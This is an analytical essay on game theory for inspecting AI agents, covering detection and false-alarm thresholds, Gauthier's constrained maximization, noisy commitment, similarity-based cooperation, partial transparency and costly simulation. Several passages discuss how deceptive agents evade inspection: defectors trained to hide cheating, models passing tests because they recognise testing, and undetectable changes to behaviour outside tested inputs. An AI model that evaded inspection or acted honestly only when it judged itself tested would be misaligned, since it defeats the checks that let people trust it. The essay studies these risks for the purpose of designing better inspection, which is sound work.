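### Adding false alarms

Capraro and Halpern's model leaves out false alarms. The two conditions below, which are not from their paper, add them using only arithmetic on the same payoffs.

Suppose first that only firm B inspects. B cooperates with an agent it clears and defects against one it flags. If A always cooperates, B clears it with probability 1 − f, and A's average payoff is b(1 − f) − c. If A always cheats, its average payoff is b(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when

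d − f ≥ c/b.

With the payoffs of the dataset exchange and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detection rate must be at least 43%, a gap of about 33 percentage points. An inspection that catches 90% of defectors but also flags 60% of honest agents is inadequate, because the gap is only 30 points. A cheat would lose little by sending a dishonest agent, since the inspection would probably have flagged an honest one too.

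This condition takes B's policy as given. When both firms choose their agents freely, both need to inspect, just as both need to read each other's programs in a program game. Let each firm's agent cooperate if it clears the other, and let the two inspections err independently at the same rates. An honest A now receives b with probability 1 − f and pays c with probability 1 − f, because it sends good data only if it has cleared B. Its average payoff is (b − c)(1 − f), compared with b(1 − d) for a cheat. The condition becomes

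(d − f)/(1 − f) ≥ c/b.

With a 10% false-alarm rate, d must be at least 40%. The threshold is slightly lower than in the one-sided case because A sometimes flags an honest B and so saves the cost of sending good data.

Two honest firms with these inspections both cooperate 81% of the time. In 18% of deals one exploits the other by mistake, and in 1% both defect. Each firm earns 1.8 on average instead of 2, so false alarms reduce the gain from cooperating by a tenth. This average holds even if the errors are not independent, because each firm's payoff is what it receives minus what it pays. If the two inspections always made the same mistakes, both firms would cooperate 90% of the time, neither would exploit the other, and the average would still be 1.8.

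### Gauthier's condition for a mixed population

These thresholds apply to an agent whose partner is an honest inspector. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considers agents who do not know what kind of partner they will meet. He compares constrained maximizers, a type of conditional cooperator, with straightforward maximizers, who take whichever action has the highest payoff for them at the time and therefore always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

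*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) sets out Gauthier's argument for the case where everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A constrained maximizer gets the payoff of mutual cooperation when it meets another constrained maximizer and the payoff of mutual defection when it does not. A straightforward maximizer always gets the payoff of mutual defection, so constraint is better if there is any chance of meeting another constrained maximizer.

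With translucent agents, some chance of success is not enough. *Morals by Agreement* gives a condition in terms of three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer will fail to recognise it, and so cooperate while the other defects.
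- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, which corresponds to the base rate.

Put the payoffs on a scale from 0, for a player whom the other exploits, to 1, for the player who exploits the other. Let u be the payoff when both defect and v the payoff when both cooperate. Every agent gets u unless one of the events above happens, so the average payoffs are

constrained maximizer: u + rp(v − u) − (1 − r)qu

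straightforward maximizer: u + rq(1 − u).

The constrained maximizer does better when

p/q > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u/[r(v − u)].

In Gauthier's example u is 1/3 and v is 2/3, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q. Gauthier supposes that constrained maximizers cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers. Then p/q is 10/3, just above the required 3. Constrained maximizers receive an average payoff of 0.411, and straightforward maximizers receive 0.400.

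An advantage this narrow depends on how common constrained maximizers are in the population. With the same p and q, they do worse than the others when their share is below 3/7 (about 43%). If they make up only a tenth of the population, p must be more than eleven times q for them to do better.

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) gives a shorter condition, in reply to an earlier essay in which Gauthier suggested that any chance of cooperating would be enough. If exploitation is worth 0 to the victim, the chance of detecting a straightforward maximizer multiplied by the payoff of mutual cooperation must exceed the payoff of mutual defection. Adding 1 to every payoff in the dataset exchange makes exploitation worth 0 to the victim, mutual defection worth 1 and mutual cooperation worth 3, so the chance of detection must exceed one third, as before.

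Gauthier's formula leaves out one kind of error. A constrained maximizer may mistake another for a straightforward maximizer and defect against it while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the argument. For the dataset exchange it is easy to include using d and f. Two honest agents average 2(1 − f) when they meet. An honest agent loses 1 whenever it fails to catch a defector, and a defector gains 3 whenever an honest agent fails to catch it. Honest agents therefore do better on average if

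1 − d < 2r(1 − f)/(1 + 2r).

| Share of conditional cooperators | Detection rate needed when f = 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 98% |

The first honest agents in a population of cheats need far better inspection than those that arrive once honesty is common. A developer could avoid this problem by releasing many honest agents at once.

Franssen still finds Gauthier's argument defective because it can show that constraint benefits one newcomer in a population of simple rule-followers, but not that it benefits rational agents who are all choosing their dispositions with one another in mind. Mintoff similarly objects that Gauthier treats other people's actions as responses to one's own choice but holds their dispositions fixed. The objection also applies to the table, because firms that see cheats doing better will start to send cheats. If the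 detection rate is 60%, honesty spreads if half start out honest but dies out if only a quarter do.

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that players' skill at detecting dispositions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows how good each player is, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People can hardly meet this condition by reading faces, but firms might come closer if they agreed on an inspection whose error rates were public.

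Mintoff also points out that two constrained maximizers may recognize each other and still not cooperate. If each will cooperate only if it expects the other to, both may wait. Proof-searching programs can avoid this problem through Löb's theorem, but other agents need a different solution. Mintoff discusses a proposal by Richmond Campbell, in which each agent looks for a separate trait in the other, such as a readiness to cooperate when it moves second and has seen its partner cooperate. An inspector could test an AI agent for this trait without finding out what the agent expects of its partner.

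### How much accuracy does reliance require?

So far the question has been whether the inspected agent benefits from honesty. The inspector has to decide whether to rely on the agent. Alice, who is thinking of handing her savings to Bobble's AI assistant, stands to gain $25,000 if it is honest and lose $100,000 if it is not, so she should rely on it only if the odds that it is honest are better than 4 to 1.

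By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, a clean inspection multiplies the odds of honesty by (1 − f)/(1 − d). Relying on a cleared agent therefore pays when

(odds of honesty before inspection) × (1 − f)/(1 − d) > loss/gain.

The next table assumes a base rate of 50%, which makes the odds before inspection 1 to 1, and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The ratios of 100 and 1,000 represent agents that handle something much more valuable than the service they provide, such as one that saves a company $10,000 a year but could do $1 million or $10 million of damage.

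| Loss ÷ gain | Probability of honesty needed | Largest share of defectors that inspection may miss | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 99.91% |

If the possible loss doubles relative to the gain, the tolerable miss rate halves. Reducing false alarms hardly helps, since even if the inspector never flagged an honest agent, the detection rate needed at a ratio of 100 would fall only from 99.1% to 99.0%. A higher share of honest agents helps more. If 90% of agents are honest, the tolerable miss rate is nine times as high, or 8.1% at a ratio of 100, and at a ratio of 4 Alice does not need an inspection at all.

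An inspector can also lower the miss rate by flagging agents on weaker evidence, though this may weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose this change raises the detection rate d from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate f from 10% to 40%. A clean result then multiplies the odds of honesty by 12 instead of 4.5, so Alice can be more confident in an agent that passes. But d − f, which determines whether an agent does better by being honest when only one side inspects, falls from 70 to 55 percentage points.

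Bobble's incentives also differ from Alice's. If Alice relies on every assistant she clears, Bobble earns $25,000 from an honest one with probability 1 − f and $150,000 from a dishonest one with probability 1 − d. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, honesty pays only if the detection rate is at least 85%. At a detection rate of 80%, Alice gains on average by trusting cleared assistants, as long as half of all assistants are honest. But companies average $30,000 by cheating and $22,500 by being honest, so more of them will cheat. Once the share of honest assistants falls below about 47%, Alice does better to keep her money in the bank. An inspection may therefore be accurate enough to rely on given today's mix of agents, but too weak to keep enough of them honest.

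### The best-disguised defector

A firm that wants to cheat can choose which dishonest agent to send, so the detection rate in all these conditions must be the rate for the defector that inspection is least likely to catch. Suppose an inspection catches 95% of agents that cheat crudely and 20% of agents trained to hide their cheating. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the detection rate is 57.5%, well above the thresholds for the dataset exchange. But a cheating firm will send the second type. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, d − f is only 10 percentage points, and the firm gains more by cheating than by cooperating.

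An agent can also make its cheating harder to detect by cheating less often. If it sends a worthless file in one deal out of ten, it saves an average of 0.1 per deal. To deter it when only the partner inspects, the partner must flag it at least 3.3 percentage points more often than an honest agent. That gap is small, but the partner has to detect it in an agent that is honest in nine deals out of ten.

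Combining several inspections can reach 99.9% if their errors are independent. Five inspections that each miss 20% of defectors would then together miss only 0.03%. If each has a 10% false-alarm rate, about 41% of honest agents would fail at least one, but an agent that passes all five would be safe enough for a ratio of 1,000. However, if a model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, it will probably pass the fifth test for the same reason it passed the first, and the true miss rate could stay close to 20%.

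### Records of past behaviour

Firms could also judge an agent by how it treated earlier partners. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies a large population in which strangers meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each sees a few of the other's past actions. A small share of the players follow fixed strategies whether or not these benefit them.

If a player gains more by cheating a cooperator than by cheating a defector, and everyone sees only their partner's own past actions, universal defection is the only stable outcome, however many actions they see. This is because a clean record marks a player as a good target. If cheating a defector gains more, full cooperation can be stable when everyone sees at least two past actions. Players then cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more.

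The dataset exchange lies exactly on the border, since cheating gains 1 whether the partner cooperates or cheats. Heller and Mohlin find that when players can also see what the partner's past opponents did, cooperation can be stable as long as cheating a cooperator gains less than half of what the victim loses, both measured against mutual cooperation. Cooperation can therefore be stable in the dataset exchange, where the cheat gains 1 and the victim loses 3. Records work best when they show only how an agent treated partners who cooperated. Cooperation can then be stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents don't damage their own records by defecting against a cheat.

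Records can work with so little information because an agent that defects may lose cooperation in many later deals. For this to work, the agent must keep the same identity and expect more deals, whereas inspection can be used on an agent that has never dealt with anyone. Records also show an agent's actions rather than its policy. Past deals are a fair guide to the next one in Heller and Mohlin's model because every deal has the same payoffs. When stakes vary, however, an agent whose policy is to cheat only when they are very high could have a perfect record until then.

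## Does cooperation survive when the signal about a policy is noisy or partial?

Cooperation can survive a noisy signal, though agents may have to cooperate less than fully. It breaks down when agents can change what they do without changing anything their partners observe.

The detection rates calculated so far assume that a firm cooperates with agents it clears and refuses those it flags. But a firm that chooses its response after seeing the result may have reason to ignore a flag. Economists found in the 1990s that this incentive can undermine a commitment even when the signal is almost perfect.

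### Bagwell's example

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The leader can expand its output or hold it steady, and the follower can cut its output or hold it steady. The table gives the leader's payoff first. The payoffs come from an example by the economist Kyle Bagwell, which Turocy (2016) works through by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds steady |
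|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds steady | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by holding steady whatever the follower does. The follower then holds steady too, and both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader should expand. The follower then prefers cutting back, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5.

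Suppose the follower's report of the leader's choice is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even this little noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. If the follower is certain that the leader expands, it will treat a report of "steady" as a mistake and cut back anyway. But then the leader can hold steady and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both hold steady, as they would if the follower had seen nothing.

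Inspection has the same problem. If every agent is honest, every flag is a false alarm, so a partner has no reason to act on one. But if no partner acts on flags, firms have no reason to send honest agents.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. With a 1% error rate, the firms play as follows:

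- The leader expands 99% of the time.
- The follower always cuts back after a report of "expanded". After a report of "steady", it cuts back 49% of the time.

The follower is willing to randomise after a report of "steady" because the report is equally likely to be right or wrong. The chance that the leader expands and the report is wrong is 99% × 1%, and the chance that the leader holds steady and the report is right is 1% × 99%. Cutting back gains the follower 1 in the first case and loses it 1 in the second. The follower cuts back 99.5% of the time if the leader expands and 49.5% of the time if the leader holds steady. The leader is therefore indifferent between expanding and holding steady. It averages 4.99 either way, which preserves nearly all of its advantage.

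If the signal's error rate is ε, the leader expands with probability 1 − ε, and the follower cuts back after a report of "steady" with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). The follower's probability falls to zero when ε reaches 25%. Turocy's calculations confirm that the equilibrium requires a signal that is right at least three quarters of the time. They also show another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader rarely expands.

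Theory alone therefore does not settle what the firms will do. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers in each version. They played five rounds, each against a new opponent. With a 1% error rate, the number of leaders who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. With perfect observation, it went from 15 to 14, and Huck and Müller suspect that some players had become bored. Noise discouraged commitment at first, but experienced players came close to the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defended.

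Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in larger groups even arbitrarily small noise can eliminate a particular outcome of the noiseless game. Except in games with special payoffs, though, at least one outcome of the noiseless game stays close to an equilibrium when the noise is small.

### Should Alice ever trust a flagged assistant?

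Bagwell's argument also applies to Alice, who is deciding whether to hand her savings to Bobble's AI assistant. Suppose her inspection flags 90% of dishonest assistants and 10% of honest ones. If she relies only on assistants that aren't flagged, Bobble averages $22,500 by sending honest ones and $15,000 by sending dishonest ones, so it sends honest ones. But if Alice knows that Bobble sends only honest assistants, she would gain by relying on flagged ones too, and then Bobble would do better by sending dishonest ones.

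The mixed equilibrium follows from the same steps as before. Alice needs odds of 4 to 1 that an assistant is honest before she relies on it, and a flag divides those odds by 9. She is indifferent about relying on a flagged assistant when the odds before inspection are 36 to 1, so Bobble sends honest assistants about 97% of the time. Alice relies on about 6% of the assistants she flags, which is just enough to make Bobble indifferent too. She averages about $21,600.

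Alice would do better if she could commit to never relying on a flagged assistant. Bobble would then always be honest, and Alice would average $22,500, even though every assistant she turned away would be honest. So when inspection is imperfect, the inspector has a commitment problem too. Alice could solve it by handing the decision to a program that Bobble can read, or by building a reputation for refusing flagged assistants.

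This difficulty does not arise in the same way in the dataset exchange. A firm there gains by defecting against a partner it has flagged, so it does not need to commit to acting on a flag. As before, it needs a partner that inspects it too.

### Cooperating with similar agents

Mutual inspection can work with very little information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees only one noisy number measuring how different their policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. The payoffs depend on a single parameter, G.

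| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | G, G | 0, G + 1 |
| A defects | G + 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating gives the other player G and costs 1. If G is 3, subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the dataset exchange.

In the simplest version, each firm chooses only a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than this threshold. The true difference between two agents is the gap between their thresholds. Each agent observes this gap plus a random error, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For example, if the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The agent with the lower threshold cooperates if its error is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time. The other agent cooperates if its error is at most 0.5, which happens 50% of the time.

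If both firms choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. Suppose firm A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to cheat a little. The gap becomes 0.1, so A's agent cooperates 80% of the time and B's cooperates 90% of the time. With the payoffs of the dataset exchange, A gains 0.2 by cooperating less often but loses 0.3 because B does too, so A's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9.

A's rate of cooperation falls twice as fast as B's, so A gains nothing from a reduction, small or large, as long as G is at least 2. This matches the earlier condition for one-sided inspection, d − f ≥ c/b, when the detection rate is 50 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate.

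When G is at least 2, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, neither threshold is above zero and both firms always defect. In the other, both firms choose the same threshold, which can be anywhere above zero up to the largest possible error. For example, two firms that both choose 0.3 are in equilibrium, even though they cooperate only 30% of the time.

The size of the error makes no difference to these results. If it ranges from 0 to 10, the firms can multiply their thresholds by 10 and behave exactly as before. A larger error makes a given change in A's threshold harder for B to notice, but that change also increases A's defection by less. This result depends on the model's tight link between how an agent behaves and how different it looks. A developer who could make an agent defect much more often with only a small change in the measured difference would escape detection as the error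 grew.

### Noise without an upper limit

Agents cannot cooperate fully if the error in the signal has no upper limit, because an agent with any finite threshold will sometimes see a difference above it and defect. An agent with no threshold always cooperates, whatever the signal, so its partner can defect freely.

With normally distributed errors and G equal to 2, each agent cooperates at most half the time. To see why, suppose both firms use the same threshold and firm A lowers its own slightly. B's agent now defects when its error falls in a narrow band just below the old threshold. A's agent now defects in a band twice as wide, because the gap has grown and its threshold has fallen.

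With G = 2, losing one point of B's cooperation hurts A as much as reducing its own cooperation by two points helps it, so A gains if its error is more likely to fall in the lower half of its band than in the upper half. A normal distribution has a single peak, above which lower errors are more likely than higher ones. A can therefore gain by slightly lowering a common threshold that is above the peak. If the threshold is at or below the peak, A loses because its error is more likely to fall in the upper half of the band.

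The threshold therefore cannot be above the peak in equilibrium, and a normally distributed error falls below the peak of its distribution half the time. Even in the best equilibrium, each agent cooperates only 50% of the time. If the errors are independent, both cooperate in 25% of deals. Each firm's average payoff is 1.5, halfway between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

This limit depends heavily on G. In the dataset exchange, where G is 3, the same test gives a maximum cooperation rate of about 96%. Normal errors therefore seriously limit cooperation when it is only just worthwhile, but have little effect when the benefit is three times the cost.

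### What a single number can support

The paper also proves a folk theorem for this setting. For any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes that combination an equilibrium. The range of outcomes is essentially the same as under full transparency, and the measure's output can be as simple as a 0 or a 1.

The proof uses a measure tailored to the intended outcome. It outputs 0 if both firms submit exactly the expected policies and 1 otherwise. Each expected policy plays its part in that outcome if the output is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. This works like CliqueBot, except that the measure checks the policies instead of the programs checking each other. The theorem therefore shows that agents need very little information, but it assumes that someone can examine the policies closely enough to produce the right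 output.

A more natural measure also makes it easier to choose among equilibria. The paper assumes that the measure treats both players alike, that it never shows an agent as more different from a copy of itself than from anything else, and that a very high reading gives little information about the other policy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma like this one, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must then give both players the same payoff. The best available equilibrium therefore can't be a lopsided arrangement like the one in which firm A always sends good data and firm B does so half the time.

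The measure has to depend on the policies themselves. Biologists and economists have studied agents that recognise one another by tags, which are labels with no connection to behaviour. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where agents see only tags, every equilibrium is mutual defection, because a firm can change its agent's policy and keep the tag. Knowing for certain that a partner comes from the same developer would not help if the developer's customers could make its agents behave however they liked.

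### Can agents learn to cooperate this way?

The paper's experiments use small neural networks, with 8,964 parameters each, in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network turns ten numbers into three, and its payoff depends on how close the networks' outputs come to two target functions, one representing cooperation and the other defection. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. Each network also receives a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differ as an input.

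The researchers trained the networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the current version of the other. None of the 26 runs that started from random networks reached a cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff was −5.26. Cooperating only with similar agents is the best response to a partner that does the same, but it has no advantage against a partner that ignores similarity. A random network is very unlikely to cooperate only with similar agents.

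In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks then cooperated almost fully with similar partners. They cooperated less once they began training against each other, but 26 of the 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, so the networks obtained a little over half of the possible gain from cooperating. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the result about equal payoffs.

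These experiments show that ordinary training can preserve a cooperative equilibrium once preparation has brought the agents near it. They provide less evidence about whether agents could resist a skilled cheat. The preparation taught the networks to tell copies from random opponents, and the paper warns that this may not teach them to recognise an opponent trained to be uncooperative. The signal was also unusually good, because the researchers measured the difference on the same 50 sets of numbers that determined the payoffs, so a network could not behave well on the test cases and badly in the game.

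### Programs that act on a belief

Duclaux and colleagues study agents that receive more than one number but may still be unsure whom they face. In their model of partial transparency, each program has a caution level between 0 and 1 and receives a belief about its opponent, which gives a probability for each candidate. The program adds up the probabilities of every candidate it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing that candidate. It cooperates if the total reaches its caution level.

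For example, DUPOC might receive a belief that its opponent is another DUPOC with 50% probability, a program that always cooperates with 30%, and one that always defects with 20%. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 80%, so it cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. DUPOC is no longer safe from exploitation, since its real opponent may be the program that always defects.

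The experiments use the same payoffs and the same library of eight programs as their study of full transparency.

| Program | When it cooperates under full transparency |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
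| EBot | If the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move |
| DUPOC | If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CUPOD | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |

Duclaux and colleagues base beliefs on the distance between programs. A program at distance x from the real opponent gets a weight proportional to exp(−x/T), so closer programs are treated as more likely. Raising T spreads the belief more evenly over all eight programs.

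For behavioural signals, the distance between two programs is the number of opponent programs in the library against which they act differently. For syntactic signals, it is the share of the code's structure that would have to change to turn one program into the other.

### How transparent must the programs be?

To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level, t. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying the opponent takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits of information. They imagine drawing one program at random from the belief and calculate how much this draw reduces the uncertainty on average. Then

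t = 1 − (uncertainty remaining, in bits)/3.

At t = 0 the belief is the same for every opponent, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent exactly.

t is not a detection rate, because it doesn't depend on which programs the signal separates. Suppose a signal reveals only which of two groups of four programs the opponent belongs to. It removes one bit of uncertainty out of three, so t is 1/3 however the programs are grouped. If one group contains all the programs that would defect against the inspector and the other contains all those that would cooperate, the signal detects every defector with no false alarms. If both groups contain the same mixture, the signal is useless for predicting defection.

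The researchers varied t in steps of 0.01, looked for equilibria at each step and reran their population simulations. The table shows the lowest t at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

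The change at each threshold was abrupt. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection when t was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of t with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time. At a caution level of 1, any doubt prevented cooperation.

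The abruptness probably comes from the caution rule. A program defects while the total is just below its caution level and cooperates as soon as the total reaches it. Cooperation averaged over the six caution levels in the table rose in steps of one sixth instead of jumping once. A population of firms with different levels of caution might therefore become cooperative more gradually.

The thresholds show how much uncertainty this particular rule can tolerate, not the minimum amount of information that cooperation requires. Each of the eight programs is at distance zero from itself and at a positive distance from the others, so the real opponent is always the most likely program in the belief when t is above zero. A program that looked only at the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent correctly, even at a very low t.

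The results also depend on an unsolved question in logic: whether the proofs that determine if DUPOC cooperates with DBot and EBot are short enough for DUPOC to find. The table assumes they are too long. If they are short enough, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at higher caution levels it is also possible at some low values of t and not at the values in between.

### Changes that a partner cannot see

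Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result about undetectable deviations that does not depend on their eight programs or on the caution rule. An undetectable deviation is a change in what an agent does that leaves everything its partner can observe about it unchanged. A player has undetectable deviations in the full sense if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, it could submit another program that takes that action when it receives that belief and that its partner cannot tell apart from the first.

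If both players have undetectable deviations, being able to inspect each other gains them nothing. Leaving aside equilibria in which the players randomise over programs, the outcomes they can sustain are exactly the original game's equilibria without randomising. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium, and that A's program takes one action and B's takes another.
2. Suppose that A would do better with a different action, given what B's program does.
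3. A can then submit a program that takes the better action and looks the same to B.
4. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it does the same thing as before.
5. A is better off, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.

A's action must therefore be its best response to B's action. The same reasoning applies to B, so the two actions form an equilibrium of the original game. Every such equilibrium also remains an equilibrium whatever the programs can observe. In the dataset exchange, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection.

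The result explains why noise and partial information can have different effects. In the model with similarity thresholds, B's agent sees only one noisy number, but any reduction in A's threshold makes a high number more likely. B's agent therefore cooperates less often on average, which can be enough to deter A from lowering its threshold. A tag with no noise can still be useless, because A can change its policy without changing its tag.

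Testing can have the same weakness. If B sees only how A's agent behaves on a set of test inputs, A can change the agent's behaviour on every other input without B noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell test inputs from those in the actual deal, and AI systems may be able to tell when someone is testing them.

The theorem covers only deviations that are completely invisible. If B has a small chance of noticing each one, cooperation may still be possible, depending on the payoffs and the error rates. Hidden changes also do not always let A cheat. For example, A might be able to secretly alter its agent's writing style but not whether the agent sends good data.

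### From eight programs to neural networks

Undetectable deviations are easier to rule out for the eight programs than for a neural network. Each program is only a few lines long, and the researchers can determine what every program does against every other, so they can define a distance that accounts for every opponent in the library. A language model might face an unlimited number of situations, and nobody can list its responses to all of them.

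The space of possible policies is also much larger. Deviations are undetectable in the full sense only if, for every program and every alternative action, another program takes that action and produces the same signal. With two actions, each signal must therefore cover at least two programs, so there can be at most half as many signals as programs. Full transparency prevents such deviations because every program produces a different signal. But an inspection report that gives each neural network one of a thousand possible scores must give vast numbers of networks the same score. This does not prove that some of them cheat undetectably, but comparing the number of scores with the number of networks can't rule it out.

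The transparency level t is also hard to apply to neural networks. With eight equally likely programs, there are three bits of uncertainty to remove, but there is no agreed list of the policies a neural network might have and no obvious way to assign them probabilities before an inspection. A developer therefore could not measure its model's t and compare it with the thresholds of 0.14 or 0.48. It is also unclear what a real agent's caution level would be, since a language model does not normally decide by adding up probabilities over a list of possible partners.

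The experiments on similarity are closer to present AI systems in one respect, because they used neural networks that learned how to respond to the signal. But the networks were tiny, and the measure of difference covered every case that affected the payoffs. An inspector of a large model would have to choose which cases to compare.

Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy programs differ from large neural networks. They expect interpretability to help by finding parts of a model's internal computation that other agents could use to predict its behaviour. By the logic of their theorem, finding those parts would support cooperation only if the developer could not change whether the model cheats without also changing them.

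## What changes when inspection is costly and optional?

If inspection costs money, Alice will sometimes skip it, and Bobble will sometimes take advantage of that. The previous calculations assumed that inspection was free and every agent was inspected. Kovařík and colleagues let Alice decide whether to pay for inspection, and find that she and Bobble can still both gain on average, although Bobble's AI occasionally steals.

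### Paying $7,000 to simulate the AI

In their game, Bobble shares part of its AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI in an isolated test environment and learn whether it will deal honestly. The simulation is always right, and Alice then hands over her savings only if the AI is honest. She can also trust the AI blindly or walk away. Bobble must choose an honest or a dishonest AI without knowing what she will do. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

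| | Honest AI | Dishonest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble cannot always be honest in equilibrium. If it were, Alice would save $7,000 by skipping the inspection, and then Bobble would gain by cheating. Any equilibrium with a deal must therefore be mixed, with each side randomising at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.

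Suppose Bobble sends a dishonest AI with probability q. Simulating saves Alice 100 when the AI is dishonest, so it is worth 100q on average. Simulating costs 7, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when 100q = 7, or q = 7%.

Suppose Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. An honest AI earns Bobble 25 either way, while a dishonest one earns 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is indifferent between the two AIs when 150(1 − s) = 25, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

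Alice's average payoff, in thousands of dollars, is 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25. Compared with no deal, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. She loses her savings about 1.2% of the time, when the AI is dishonest and she trusts it without inspecting it.

### What happens as inspection gets cheaper

The same steps work for other simulation costs.

| Cost of simulating | Dishonest AIs | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
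|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| over $20,000 | no deal | never | 0 | 0 |

A lower cost doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which haven't changed. If she simulated more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would always be honest, and she would have no reason to pay for simulations. Instead, a lower cost makes Alice willing to simulate against a smaller risk, so the rate of cheating that leaves her indifferent falls. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A change in cost leaves the simulator's strategy the same and changes the other player's linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can change abruptly, such as $20,000 here.

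No deal is also still an equilibrium. If Bobble sends only dishonest AIs, Alice already knows what a simulation would show, so she walks away without running one. Since she will walk away, Bobble gains nothing by switching to an honest AI.

When simulation is free, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble is always honest and both sides gain $25,000. The no-deal equilibrium also exists, but it is fragile because even a small chance that Bobble is honest gives Alice a reason to simulate. If someone pays Alice even slightly more than the simulation costs, she simulates regardless of what she expects to find. Bobble can then make money only by being honest, so the no-deal equilibrium disappears.

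### Which games does simulation improve?

Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to what they call generalised trust games. In these games, if the player who might be simulated could commit to an action, and the other player saw this and chose its best response, both would do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Alice's game qualifies because Bobble would commit to honesty, and each side would get $25,000 instead of nothing. The dataset exchange does not qualify, because firm A would still cheat even if firm B committed to sending good data.

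The theorem is that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, every generalised trust game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do better than in any equilibrium without simulation. Its one technical condition is that when several responses to an action are equally good for the simulator, they must also be equally good for the other player. In games outside this class, the ability to simulate can leave one or both players worse off.

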